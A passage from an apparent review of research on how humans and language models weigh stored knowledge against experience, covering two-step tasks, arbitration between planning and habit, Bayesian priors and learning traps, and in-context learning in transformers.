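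In the experiments, a cue showed whether the stakes on each turn were low or high. The researchers estimated the arbitration weight w separately for low and high stakes. The figures below come from a version of their model in which every other parameter could also change with the stakes.

| | Revised task (98 people) | Original task (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median w, low stakes | 0.65 | 0.17 |
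| Median w, high stakes | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Test for a change in w | p = 0.002 | p = 0.63 |

High stakes made people more model-based only in the task where planning increases reward, and the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant (p = 0.014). In both tasks, people chose the higher-value option more consistently when the stakes were high, so those in the original task had noticed the stakes.

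A weight that follows recent prediction errors can't easily explain this, because the stakes could change from one turn to the next, and a cue about stakes doesn't show how accurate either system has been. The simple rule doesn't fit perfectly either, since it predicts that people will switch outright between planning and habit, whereas the estimated weights mostly shifted by degrees. The experiments also did not measure C independently, so the evidence for a cost of effort comes from the choices it is supposed to explain.

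In a simpler analysis of the revised task, high stakes strengthened the influence of planning on choice but left the influence of model-free learning unchanged. This is weak evidence against a trade-off. When Kool and colleagues ran the same analysis on 100 simulated experiments in which control did shift, it detected the change in planning in 99 of them but the change in model-free learning in only 9.

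### Learning when to plan

Most situations come without a cue about the stakes. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn from experience that planning is useful. The researchers gave 140 students the revised task. For the first 125 turns, the pair of ships changed on 80% of turns for one group and on 20% for the other. In the example above, G would be 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Both groups then played another 125 turns in which the pair changed half the time. The researchers did not tell the students how often the pair would change.

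In this final part, the average weight was 0.79 for students used to frequent changes and 0.67 for the others (p < 0.01, one-sided), a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate analysis, the groups did not differ reliably in how often they returned to the same planet after a good or bad outcome.

The students had little incentive to plan. In simulations by Held and colleagues, a learner's weight explained only about 3% of the variation in earnings when changes were frequent (r = 0.17) and almost none when they were rare (r = 0.04). The students also received no bonus for their points.

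Held and colleagues interpret the result as people learning what planning is worth, but an arbiter that favors the more reliable system might also produce it. When the pairs keep alternating, a model-free learner's values are more often out of date, so its predictions should be worse and the arbiter should give it less control. Habit might also explain the result, because students who had seen mostly repetitions were more inclined to stay with the same ship regardless of reward (p = 0.046).

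People can also learn a model of a task without using it to choose. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants' mouse movements in the classic task showed that they often knew which situation was coming, but they didn't use this knowledge in their first choice. The cost-benefit account predicts this when using the knowledge doesn't increase reward. The finding also means that a low w is poor evidence that someone has failed to learn how a task works.

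### When the model trains the habit

Both kinds of rule assume that two systems compete at the moment of choice, but a model could also contribute beforehand. In DYNA, an architecture Sutton proposed in 1990, every choice depends on model-free values. Between choices, the model generates simulated experiences, which update the model-free values as real ones would.

Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for this kind of cooperation in an experiment with four parts:

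1. Participants learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one.
2. They chose between A and B for money. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent.
3. They started directly on the green or blue screen and chose between two further pictures. The green screen's pictures paid 1 and 2 cents, and the blue screen's paid 10 and 25.
4. They chose between A and B again, ten times, without seeing the rewards. Each turn ended there, so A was still the better choice.

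A model-free learner would keep choosing A in the fourth part because it had never experienced B followed by 25 cents. A planner who understood that the turn ended after one choice would also keep choosing A. A DYNA learner, however, imagines choosing B and going on to the blue screen. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such replay raises the value of B from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 25 − 1) = 3.5. A replay of A, which leads to only 2 more cents, raises its value from 2 to 2.2, so B now has the higher value.

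Some participants had to count high-pitched tones at the same time, a distraction meant to make the model harder to use. The table shows how often people chose B.

| Experiment and condition | Part 2 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no tones | 12% | 56% |
| 1: tones in part 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 2: tones in part 3, 30 turns | 13% | 33% |
| 2: tones in part 3, 50 turns | 10% | 54% |
| 3: tones in part 3, no rest | 12% | 40% |
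| 3: tones in part 3, then three minutes of music | 11% | 54% |
| 4B: no tones | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: tones in part 4 | 8% | 48% |

People changed their preferences less when they were distracted while learning about the later rewards. Extra turns or a short rest made up for the distraction, as they should if replay takes time. Distraction during the final choices made no difference, although it should have disrupted anyone who was planning then.

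Participants may have misunderstood the last part and planned for both steps. In the first three experiments, they were asked to use what they had learned over the whole experiment, which could have encouraged this. In experiment 4B, participants were told that rewards did not depend on second-stage choices, but they still chose B almost half the time. People could also have worked out once, before the last part, that B was better and then remembered the conclusion, which would be hard to distinguish from DYNA. Gershman and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every competitive account.

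A drug study supports a different form of cooperation. In *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021), 62 people played a game in which each of four vehicles visited two destinations. On some turns, participants chose a pair of vehicles and an unseen ghost picked one of them. Both vehicles shared the first destination, so only the second revealed the ghost's choice. Someone who knows the routes can then work out which vehicle deserves credit for the rewards, which a purely model-free learner cannot do.

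Each person played once after taking levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, and once after a placebo. Levodopa strengthened the tendency to credit the vehicle the ghost had picked. The researchers found no evidence that it changed ordinary model-free or model-based choice.

Cooperation makes w harder to interpret. A farmer who spends the winter thinking about the falling price of wheat may lower the grassland's stored value and then choose by habit in spring. The choice would look model-free even though it depended on a model, and it would take little effort because the farmer had already done the thinking. An arbiter could also treat agreement between the two sources as independent confirmation, even though one had influenced the other.

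### Wrong models that look like habits

Another doubt is whether the original two-step task detects model-free learning at all. Suppose a participant in the spaceship game wrongly believes that the ships' routes change from time to time. Ship A makes its rarer trip to the blue planet, and the participant finds treasure there. The participant thinks ship A now flies to the blue planet, so takes it again. If there had been no treasure, the participant would have taken ship B to avoid the blue planet. This participant plans on every turn, but stays with the same ship after a reward and switches ships after no reward, as a model-free learner would.

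Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that misunderstandings of the task can explain much of the apparent mixture of planning and habit. They had set out to study habits but got results that neither kind of learning could explain, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with a story that gave physical causes for events. On average, people with the new instructions behaved much more like pure planners, with little or no sign of model-free learning. They also showed in simulations that a planner with a wrong model can look like a mixture of the two systems.

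These experiments together had only 45 participants, and the result is disputed. When 59 new participants received the same improved instructions, their choices again showed both influences. Leaving out people who had failed questions about the task made little difference. Misunderstanding is also a less natural explanation for the experiments with irrelevant colours and sides, where people still learned from coincidences after passing a ten-question quiz.

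People with a correct model of the task can also make choices that look model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers people who treat two key presses, such as "right, then left", as one unit and carry out both wherever the first one takes them. If the sequence earns a reward, such a planner will tend to repeat it, even if the first press led somewhere it rarely leads. In the original task, this planner and a model-free learner respond the same way.

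Held and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on a strict division. Their prediction requires only that the more elaborate strategy takes more effort and is more useful when the pairs alternate. The less effortful strategy might be a habit or a crude model. On this view, the cost-benefit rule could hold even if the model-free system is really something else, although w would no longer measure that system's share of control.

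### What people do without an explanation

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, built a simpler two-step task to test what people do without instructions. Participants pressed an arrow key to choose an upper or lower circle. A circle on the left or right then lit up, and pressing its key sometimes produced a coin. Each first choice led to its usual side 80% of the time. The chances of a coin were often 80% on one side and 20% on the other, and these reversed from time to time.

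The 67 healthy volunteers knew none of this at the start. In the first 300 turns, they tended to repeat rewarded choices and showed no reliable sign of taking rare transitions into account. By the third session of 300 turns, only 10 of the 67 showed detectable model-based control. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the remaining 57. In the next session, 21 of those 41 used model-based control, compared with 1 of the 16 who received no explanation.

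Haste doesn't seem to explain why people planned so little. In another group of 20, who had to wait a second before each key press, only 3 were using a detectable mixture of planning and model-free control by the third session. The cost-benefit account isn't enough by itself either, because people who planned more in this task also earned more (r = 0.41). But people can hardly weigh the benefit of a model they don't have, and an explanation of the task could make planning both easier and more accurate.

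Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether their participants were planning with wrong models of the task. Three simulated planners with false beliefs fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. Rewards also influenced people from the start of the first session, when they had had little chance to form any model. These results support the view that people really do use model-free learning in an unfamiliar task without instructions. They don't settle whether people also learn this way in the original task, where they receive extensive instructions.

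The explanation also seemed to change the model-free part of the fitted model. How much a first choice gained or lost value now depended more on the side it led to and less on whether a coin appeared on that turn. The researchers suggest that the sides became more distinct in people's minds once they knew the sides mattered. Telling people how a task works may therefore change what they learn by trial and error, as well as how much they rely on it.

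### The cost of stored knowledge

All of these demands concern a model that people learned for the task. The farmer already knows that deserts are dry, and recalling this may take hardly any effort, though working out how rainfall, crops and prices will combine takes more. Trial and error takes little effort once the farmer has a value to look up, but getting that value means planting fields and accepting poor harvests.

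Suppose recalling a fact or looking up a value takes effort worth 1 unit of yield, and thinking through a full plan takes 10. Over ten seasons, relying on the names takes 10 units of effort. Trying both fields and then keeping to the better one takes the same effort, but the farmer also loses 50 units in the season on the worse field. Stored knowledge may therefore guide the farmer faster and with less loss until there are some harvests to go on, which would reverse the usual ranking of fast habit and slow model. If the names are wrong, however, the farmer loses 50 units every season by trusting them, far more than the effort saved.

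Response times provide little evidence for or against this argument. A direct test would set a familiar name against a well-learned value and time people's choices. In the task with circles, people pressed the second key after 399 milliseconds on average when the usual side lit up and 514 when the other side did. This difference appeared in the first session, before their choices showed signs of planning. People could use what they had learned about the task to prepare a movement quickly, but this is little evidence of how quickly they make a deliberate choice. Gershman and colleagues found no relation between response times and how far people's preferences changed.

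*Episodic and semantic memories in cognitive planning* (Alves, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, came closer to the question by building stored knowledge into a two-step task. In the semantic version, a picture of a tree usually led to a choice between fruits, and a globe usually led to a choice between a train and an aeroplane. In the other version, abstract patterns led to measuring or musical instruments, so people had to learn the links from experience. Alves expected the familiar links to encourage planning.

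Alves recruited 21 relatives, friends and colleagues of the researchers, who played both versions for 20 minutes each. Their choices showed both model-free and model-based influences, and neither influence differed reliably between versions. First choices took 1,105 milliseconds on average with familiar links and 1,058 without them (p = 0.50). Participants scored slightly lower with familiar links, 134 points against 143 (p = 0.055).

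The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants also had only two links to learn, and all of them could describe the links correctly afterwards in both versions, so stored knowledge could add little. Alves noticed that several rare transitions in a row led some participants to ask whether the links had changed, and that such runs seemed to disturb participants less in the semantic version. This observation is anecdotal, but it suggests that familiar links might protect people from forming the kind of wrong model that can be mistaken for a habit.

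Participants could use the familiar links to predict where a choice would probably lead, but not which fruit or vehicle would bring a reward. The links were also always helpful. If the tree had usually led to the train and the aeroplane, the same task could have shown whether people plan with a false association, and how long they take to stop using it.

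## Combining knowledge and experience by Bayesian inference

The arbiters described so far compare two separate estimates. Bayesian inference combines stored knowledge and experience into a single estimate, so no arbiter is needed. The semantic prior becomes a probability distribution over the average yields a field might have. Each harvest then shifts probability towards the averages that would make such a harvest likely. Sources with greater certainty have more influence on the resulting estimate.

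### How many harvests a belief is worth

Suppose the farmer expects 70 from the grassland, with a standard deviation of 10, which means being about 68% sure that the true average lies between 60 and 80. Single harvests vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 20. The precision of a source is 1 divided by its variance, and with normal distributions Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision. After n harvests with an average yield of y, the estimate is

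(70/10² + n·y/20²) / (1/10² + n/20²) = (4 × 70 + n·y) / (4 + n)

The prior counts as four harvests because it is four times as precise as one harvest. After n harvests, its share of the estimate is 4/(4 + n). This share acts as an arbitration weight that falls automatically as harvests accumulate. The estimates are the same as those from the farmer's earlier rule, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with a learning rate of 1/5 for the first harvest, 1/6 for the second, and so on.

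Now suppose the name is misleading. The grassland's true average is 30, while the farmer expects 40 from the desert. The farmer's average estimate for the grassland after n harvests is 30 + 160/(4 + n), which drops below 40 at the 13th harvest, making the desert look better. For a more confident farmer, whose prior has a standard deviation of 5, the prior counts as much as 16 harvests, and the average estimate takes 49 harvests to drop below 40.

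| Harvests | Weight on the name (prior s.d. 10) | Average estimate | Weight on the name (prior s.d. 5) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70.0 | 1.00 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.80 | 62.0 |
| 13 | 0.24 | 39.4 | 0.55 | 52.1 |
| 49 | 0.08 | 33.0 | 0.25 | 39.8 |

Both farmers expected the same yield, so the 36 extra seasons are due entirely to the second farmer's greater confidence. Both were too confident, since a true average of 30 is four standard deviations below what the first farmer expected and eight below what the second did. They had treated such a field as almost impossible.

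### The sampling trap

These farmers at least find out that they were wrong. Suppose instead that the grassland really yields 40 and the desert 60. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the average estimate for the grassland is 40 + 120/(4 + n), which falls toward 40 but never below it. A farmer who always plants the field with the higher estimate therefore tends never to try the desert, even though the estimate for the grassland becomes more accurate.

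A run of bad harvests can still push the estimate below 40, but about half of such farmers would still not have tried the desert after 95 seasons. If the grassland's true average were 45, about 96% would never try the desert, however long they farmed. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience.

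The problem is not limited to unlucky choices of numbers. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read all earlier reviews and then pick whichever of two products looks better. Because they all have the same information, together they behave like one learner who never explores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior favours the first product by Δ on average, the probability that no customer ever tries the second is at least Δ. For a farmer whose fields can average anything from 0 to 100, a gap of 30 makes this probability at least 30%.

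The proof starts with the farmer's initial estimate of the difference between the fields, which is 30. Bayesian learners cannot expect their estimates to rise or fall, so the average over all possible histories stays at 30. In histories where the farmer eventually tries the desert, the estimated difference is zero or less at that moment. In histories where the farmer never does, it is at most 100. The average can therefore be 30 only if at least 30% of histories are ones where the farmer never tries the desert.

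This result assumes that the prior correctly describes how good fields tend to be, so in many of these histories the desert is worse and the farmer loses nothing by avoiding it. But under fairly general conditions the untried option is sometimes better, and a learner who avoids it then loses something on every turn.

Customers who make several purchases in a row have a reason to explore, because what they learn can improve their later choices. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that this incentive usually isn't enough. If each customer makes a fixed number of choices, each with a small cost, the group may still give up on the better option after a few tries.

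The trap mostly preserves beliefs that are too pessimistic, as in the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that some bias remains even if people sample unpromising options less often rather than avoiding them completely. Suppose an option pays zero on average, and a learner tries it twice. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. On average, the extra tries bring a first average of 1 down to 1/6, but bring a first average of −1 up only to −2/3. With normally distributed payoffs, about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

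Bayesian learners who start with a correct prior have no such bias on average. Even so, if they sample more when their first impression is good, most of them end up with an estimate below the prior mean, while a minority with high estimates keeps the average at the prior mean.

### Exploring when the prior is too confident

To escape the trap, the farmer needs a reason to plant a field that looks worse. One method, Thompson sampling, has the farmer draw one value at random each season from the current beliefs about each field and plant the field with the higher draw. Another method adds a bonus for uncertainty, such as two standard deviations, to each estimate. Both make the farmer more willing to try fields whose yields are still uncertain.

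The table shows these methods applied to the trap, assuming that every grassland harvest yields exactly 40 and that the farmer starts equally confident about both fields.

| | Prior s.d. 10 | Prior s.d. 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling: chance of planting the desert in the first season | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| Thompson sampling: chance after 12 grassland harvests | 25% | 0.3% |
| Thompson sampling: chance of trying the desert within ten seasons | 72% | 0.4% |
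| Uncertainty bonus: grassland harvests before trying the desert | 10 | 69 |

Halving the standard deviation nearly eliminates exploration within the first ten seasons. Both methods use the farmer's uncertainty to decide what to explore, so a farmer who is wrongly certain about the desert sees little reason to test it. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) prove that a strong prior reduces losses when it favours the truth but can greatly increase them when it gives the truth a low probability. They conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little.

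Optimism that doesn't come from the prior is more robust. In the model of customers and reviews, Banihashem and colleagues found that a group can do much better if even a small fraction of its members are optimistic about options with few reviews. The optimists try these options, and everyone else learns from the results. Neither mild nor extreme pessimism helped.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separately measured two skills, collecting good evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it. In each game, one of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without earning anything, and then had to name the 90% button. Nothing about the buttons hinted at the answer, so the task did not involve stored semantic knowledge.

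An ideal Bayesian player would name the right button in 67.8% of games. Human participants did so in about 61%, similar to the best language models. To find out why players fell short, the researchers calculated how well each would have done by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had collected. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, reduced the language models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced their losses from poor choices of what to test by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but all of them chose what to test worse than people did.

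### Hints as limits on what to believe

The farmer's prior gives each field an expected yield, but people often know something less specific, such as that one field is better than another. *Learning from language and experience* (Ho and Gureckis, 2023) presents a Bayesian model that can use such statements in a bandit task, and tests it in simulations. *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment. The experimenters supplied the statements, so the results apply to stored semantic knowledge only by analogy.

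Let μ be the list of the arms' average rewards, h the history of choices and rewards, and l the hint. The learner's belief is

P(μ | h, l) ∝ P₀(μ) × P(h | μ) × exp(γ f(μ))

The first term is the prior without the hint, the second is the evidence from experience, and the third comes from the hint. The function f scores how well a possible set of averages fits the hint, and γ sets how strongly the hint counts. The 2023 version had no γ, which is the same as setting it to 1.

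| Hint | f(μ) |
|---|---|
| "Arm 3 is the best" | 0 if true, −∞ if false |
| "One of the arms is more than 25" | 0 if true of at least one arm, otherwise −∞ |
| "Arm 1 is around 40" | −\|μ₁ − 40\| |
| "Arm 1 is similar to arm 2" | −\|μ₁ − μ₂\| |

Because exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, telling the farmer that the grassland is the better field would eliminate every possibility in which the desert yields more. A vaguer hint, such as "around 40", only makes some possibilities less likely. If the farmer knows nothing else, this hint with γ = 1 puts about 63% of the probability within 1 point of 40. With γ = 0.1, the same 63% covers the range from 30 to 50. For a vague hint, γ therefore controls how spread out the farmer's beliefs are, as the width of the farmer's prior does.

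The simulated learner first uses the rewards to update its beliefs about each arm, with the same precision weighting as the farmer. It then draws many possible sets of average rewards, weights each set by how well it fits the hint, and uses Thompson sampling to choose an arm. In Ho and Gureckis's simulations, the three arms had average rewards of 40, 41 and 60, and helpful and misleading hints changed how often the learner chose the best arm.

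Under this formula, a definite but false hint gives the truth a probability of zero, which no amount of experience can raise. Changing γ makes no difference unless γ is set to zero. A learner that might receive false information therefore needs to assign some probability to the hint being wrong.

In the 2025 experiment, 61 people each played 15 games. In each game they chose among five arms 20 times, with a helpful hint, a misleading hint or no hint on screen. Su and colleagues compared the players with the simulated Bayesian learner and with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices. All three did best with helpful hints and worst with misleading ones.

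People and Centaur tended to check even the most helpful hint. When the hint named the best arm, they usually chose that arm first but then tried others for five to seven turns. The Bayesian learner, which treated the hint as certain, chose the best arm almost every time. People may have doubted the hint, or they may have been curious about the other arms.

Choices also improved during games with misleading hints, and Su and colleagues conclude that people and models learned from the rewards that the hints were untrue. Their main example doesn't establish this. The arms paid 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, and the hint said that the arm paying 20 was better than the arm paying 60, so someone could believe it to the end and still find the arm paying 70. The earlier experiments with false instructions were a harder test, because the instruction concerned one of the two options people had to choose between.

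To compare choices in more detail, the researchers calculated how often people and each model chose each arm on each turn. They measured the dissimilarity between people and each model as 1 minus the correlation between these frequencies, so 0 means an identical pattern.

| Hint | Centaur | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Helpful | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Misleading | 0.11 | 0.80 |

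Centaur resembled people much more closely than the Bayesian learner did in every condition. The Bayesian learner matched people equally poorly with a helpful hint and with no hint, so the way it uses language can't be the only problem. It may explore differently from people even when it has only rewards to learn from. Centaur predicts people's choices better, but it does not explain how people combine a hint with experience.

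### Learning the rules of a game from play and advice

In a bandit task, a hint can only be about rewards. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2026) extended the Bayesian approach to video games, where players also have to work out what the objects do and how to win. The ten games used plain coloured squares, so players could not rely on what the objects looked like. Some players received written advice from someone who had already played. This gave them knowledge before they started, though it came from another player's experience.

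The model considers many possible sets of game rules, which the researchers call theories. If T is a theory, E the player's experience and L the advice, then

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior P(T) favours theories with fewer rules. To calculate P(E | T), the model replays its own actions under each theory and checks how often the same events occur. To calculate P(L | T), it uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to estimate the probability that someone who believed the theory would write exactly that advice.

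Suppose a model assigns a probability of 25% to the theory that yellow squares are deadly, and then receives the message "avoid yellow". If a player who believed yellow was deadly would be ten times as likely to write this as one who did not, the odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%. Touching a yellow square and surviving would then almost rule out the theory.

With only five types of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the model keeps just 20 at a time. It drops unlikely ones and changes others one rule at a time. The language model also generates candidate rules that fit the advice. The model favors interactions that should help it win, but it also explores by favoring interactions for which its 20 theories predict different outcomes.

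The researchers analysed data from 120 people, each of whom played five games. Forty learned from experience alone, forty also read advice from a person, and forty read advice generated by the model. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and reflect both how many levels players finished and how quickly they finished them.

| | People | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Median attempts needed, experience alone | 4 | 2.5 |
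| Median attempts needed, with human advice | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Gain in score from human advice | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Gain in score from the model's advice | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The model's advice helped people about as much as human advice did, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The model learned less from people, whose messages often included analogies, general strategies or feelings that it could not easily turn into rules. Advice was little help to people in games that mainly required fast reactions.

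Three other programs served as baselines. One that knew the true rules solved most games in its first life, which suggests that working out the rules was the main difficulty. A reinforcement learning program that started from scratch did not finish a single level in ten lives. Llama 3.1 70B, playing by itself with prompts to reason and plan, never finished more than one level of any game. That model is from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about what current language models can do.

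Colas and colleagues also found that, in four games, people and models who had read a warning about a danger died from it between 37% and 67% less often. But 11% of the human messages contained errors. One wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model who received it avoided green blocks completely for their first three lives, while other players touched them about five times on average in the same period. A single touch would have revealed the mistake. This is only one message, but it shows how bad advice can lead to the sampling trap.

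Colas and colleagues explain that the model also treats advice as if it came from someone who knows the true rules. Experience can overrule a false claim, but the model then gives no less weight to the adviser's other claims. The researchers suggest that future models should estimate how reliable advice is, which would bring back something like an arbiter.

### When people change the weight of evidence

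The farmer's calculation requires people to be more open to new evidence when they are uncertain. Kiely, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*. Their 120 participants did up to six tasks in which the correct answer could change without warning. In this study, "prior" means what someone believed after the previous turn, so it is knowledge learned within the task.

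In one task, a boy catches fish from one of three ponds. Each pond yields fish of its own colour 80% of the time. Participants say which pond each fish came from, but do not find out whether they were right. Another task uses three slot machines that usually pay 0, 10 or 100 points, and participants see the result of each choice.

The researchers let λ, the assumed chance that a pond yields its main colour, vary with confidence. A higher λ gives each fish more weight as evidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the boy is at the yellow pond, gives the other two 5% each, and then sees a blue fish. Their confidence in the yellow pond falls to 67% if λ is 0.8, but only to 79% if λ is 0.65.

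The model sets λ on each turn with

λ = R_u − B(p) × (R_u − R_c)

where p is the person's confidence in the most likely answer. R_u is the value of λ when the person is completely uncertain and R_c its value when they are certain. B(p) rises from 0 to 1, along a curve that the researchers fit to each person. R_c can also be higher than R_u, in which case people give evidence more weight as they become more confident.

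In simulations with three options, the best strategy was to start with λ close to 1 and lower it to about 0.65 as confidence increased. People came fairly close to this. Their average λ fell from 0.91 to 0.75 in the fishing task and from 0.78 to 0.64 in the slot machine task. The pattern also held in the fishing task with two ponds, and when participants lost points for wrong answers instead of gaining them for right ones.

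This pattern did not hold in two versions of the slot machine task, one with only two machines and one where the machines took points away. In both, the average λ stayed about the same whatever people's confidence, because one group gave evidence less weight as their confidence grew and the other gave it more. With two machines, both groups earned about the same. When the machines took points away, the 22 of 53 people who gave evidence more weight as their confidence grew did worse than the others.

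The fitted curves don't show why these people differed, and the groups were similar in age, sex, education and income. The results also don't show whether people treat lifelong knowledge the same way as a belief they formed a few turns earlier. But they are a reason not to assume that everyone weights evidence by its precision, even in a simple task.

### Where an arbiter would behave differently

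Bayesian weighting and the arbiters from earlier sections often lead to the same choices, since both reduce the influence of names as good evidence from harvests accumulates. They can differ when harvests become more variable. If the standard deviation of a harvest doubles from 20 to 40, the first farmer's prior counts as much as 16 harvests, and overturning it takes 49 seasons instead of 13. An arbiter that compares recent prediction errors would not necessarily give the names more weight, because variable harvests increase the errors of both sources.

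Bayesian weights also don't depend on the stakes, because multiplying the value of every harvest by five doesn't change how precise the farmer's knowledge is. An arbiter that weighs reward against effort would respond to the higher stakes by giving more control to whichever source is more accurate but takes more effort. People did plan more at high stakes in the revised two-step task, but they were using a task model they had learned during the task, and no comparable result exists for stored knowledge.

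A Bayesian farmer can respond to surprise, as the arbiter does, by doubting the names. Without that doubt, the Bayesian weight depends only on the number of harvests, not on how badly the name predicted them. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 10% chance that the previous owner named the fields at random, in which case each field's average would be drawn from a distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. After three grassland harvests averaging 30, the probability of random names rises to 61%. The estimate for the grassland falls to 42, while the estimate for the desert rises from 40 to 46, so the farmer switches after 3 harvests instead of 13.

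The farmer's estimate for the desert rose, even though the farmer had not planted it, because the poor harvests cast doubt on both names. This doubt can also free the farmer from the trap. If the grassland keeps yielding 40, the farmer tries the desert after eight harvests. A farmer with an arbiter that tracks the reliability of names behaves in much the same way, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from their choices alone. Both should also become more sceptical about the names of other fields, while a farmer who learns about each field separately would not.

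Telling farmers that the names were random could reveal more. A farmer who kept the two sources separate could stop using the names at once, while one who remembered only the combined estimate could not. This is similar to the difference between override and distortion in the experiments on false instructions.

People's estimates could also show whether they combine sources or switch between them. After four grassland harvests averaging 30, a farmer who combines the name and the harvests would say about 50 each time. A farmer who switches, relying on each half the time, would sometimes say 70 and sometimes 30. Both farmers' answers would average about 50, but the second farmer's would vary much more. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* explains that switching between sight and hearing should likewise make responses more variable when the two disagree.

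In that study, a switching model could fit the responses of the youngest participants well. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* found little switching, estimating its probability at about 0.2, and concluded that people were more likely to be combining the two senses. A similar test with names and harvests could rule out an arbiter that uses only one source at a time, but not an arbiter that mixes the two sources' values, because that would also give an answer near 50.

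## Language models that learn from rewards in their input

The computational models in the previous sections each contain a rule for combining knowledge with experience, such as an arbitration weight or Bayes' rule. Language models have no such built-in rule, but they often have to choose between relying on what they learned from text and relying on the rewards in their input.

### Two sources in one calculation

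A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to text. This in-weights knowledge includes the association between deserts and poor harvests. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the model. If the model plays the farmer, the game software adds the result of each harvest to the text the model receives before its next choice. The model can then improve only through in-context learning, which means learning from its current input without any change to its weights.

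Training produces both a model's in-weights knowledge and its ability to learn in context, so the two are not separate systems. The weights determine what the model expects from a desert and also how it interprets a list of harvests.

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different parts of the text, such as a field's name and its past yields, and fixed weights transform the result. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every word or part of a word that could come next. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

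Suppose the names raise the grassland's score by 3 relative to the desert's, while the harvests so far lower it by 2. The model then chooses the grassland with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the harvests lower the score by 4 instead, the probability is 27%. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how reliable the names have been.

A real network does not divide so neatly, because the effect of a yield can depend on the name next to it. Training might also lead a network to do something like arbitration, such as giving less attention to names after several surprises. But the architecture doesn't require this, and it has no arbitration weight that researchers could look up, so they have to infer the balance from the model's choices.

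Models that write out their reasoning before answering have another way to compare the two sources. If a model writes that the names seem wrong, that sentence becomes part of its input and can affect what it chooses.

### How success in context limits what the weights learn

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, studied small transformers whose weights kept changing while they learned a new task. One task came from an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined one coordinate and species the other. People saw 9 of the 25 animals, then had to place the rest. 47 of 58 people worked out the system when the examples came in blocks, for instance all the animals of one colour and then all those of one species, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples came in mixed order.

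A transformer trained from scratch could learn only by changing its weights. It learned the nine examples better in mixed order than in blocks, because in blocks the later examples overwrote the earlier ones. It did not learn to place the other animals in either case. Russin and colleagues then trained networks on 12,000 versions of the task, always in blocks. When these networks received nine examples of a new version in their input, again in blocks, they placed the other animals almost perfectly with their weights frozen.

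The researchers next allowed the weights of these practised networks to change as well. A network that could already solve the task from its input made few errors, and since errors drive changes to the weights, its weights hardly changed.

The same would happen to a farmer with a notebook. Suppose the farmer remembers the grassland as worth 50, but the notebook records a yield of 25 every year. The farmer predicts 25, harvests 25 and has no prediction error, so the remembered value stays at 50. If the farmer then loses the notebook, the farmer will expect 50 again.

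To test this, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the networks' attention to some of the examples. The networks generalized worse and made more errors, but they remembered more when the examples were no longer in the input. People show a similar trade-off when they learn from rewards. With more to hold in working memory, they learn more slowly but retain more later. Brain signals of reward prediction error are also weaker when working memory is enough for the task.

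This interaction differs from arbitration because success in context reduces how much the weights learn, not how much they control a choice. The interaction also concerns knowledge gained during the task. In these networks, changes to the weights correspond to people's gradual trial and error, but in a language model that plays the farmer, the weights are fixed and hold the stored knowledge. Even if the desert yields 75 many times in one game, the model starts the next game with its old association unless someone retrains it or includes the earlier harvests in the input.

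### Misleading names in a bandit task

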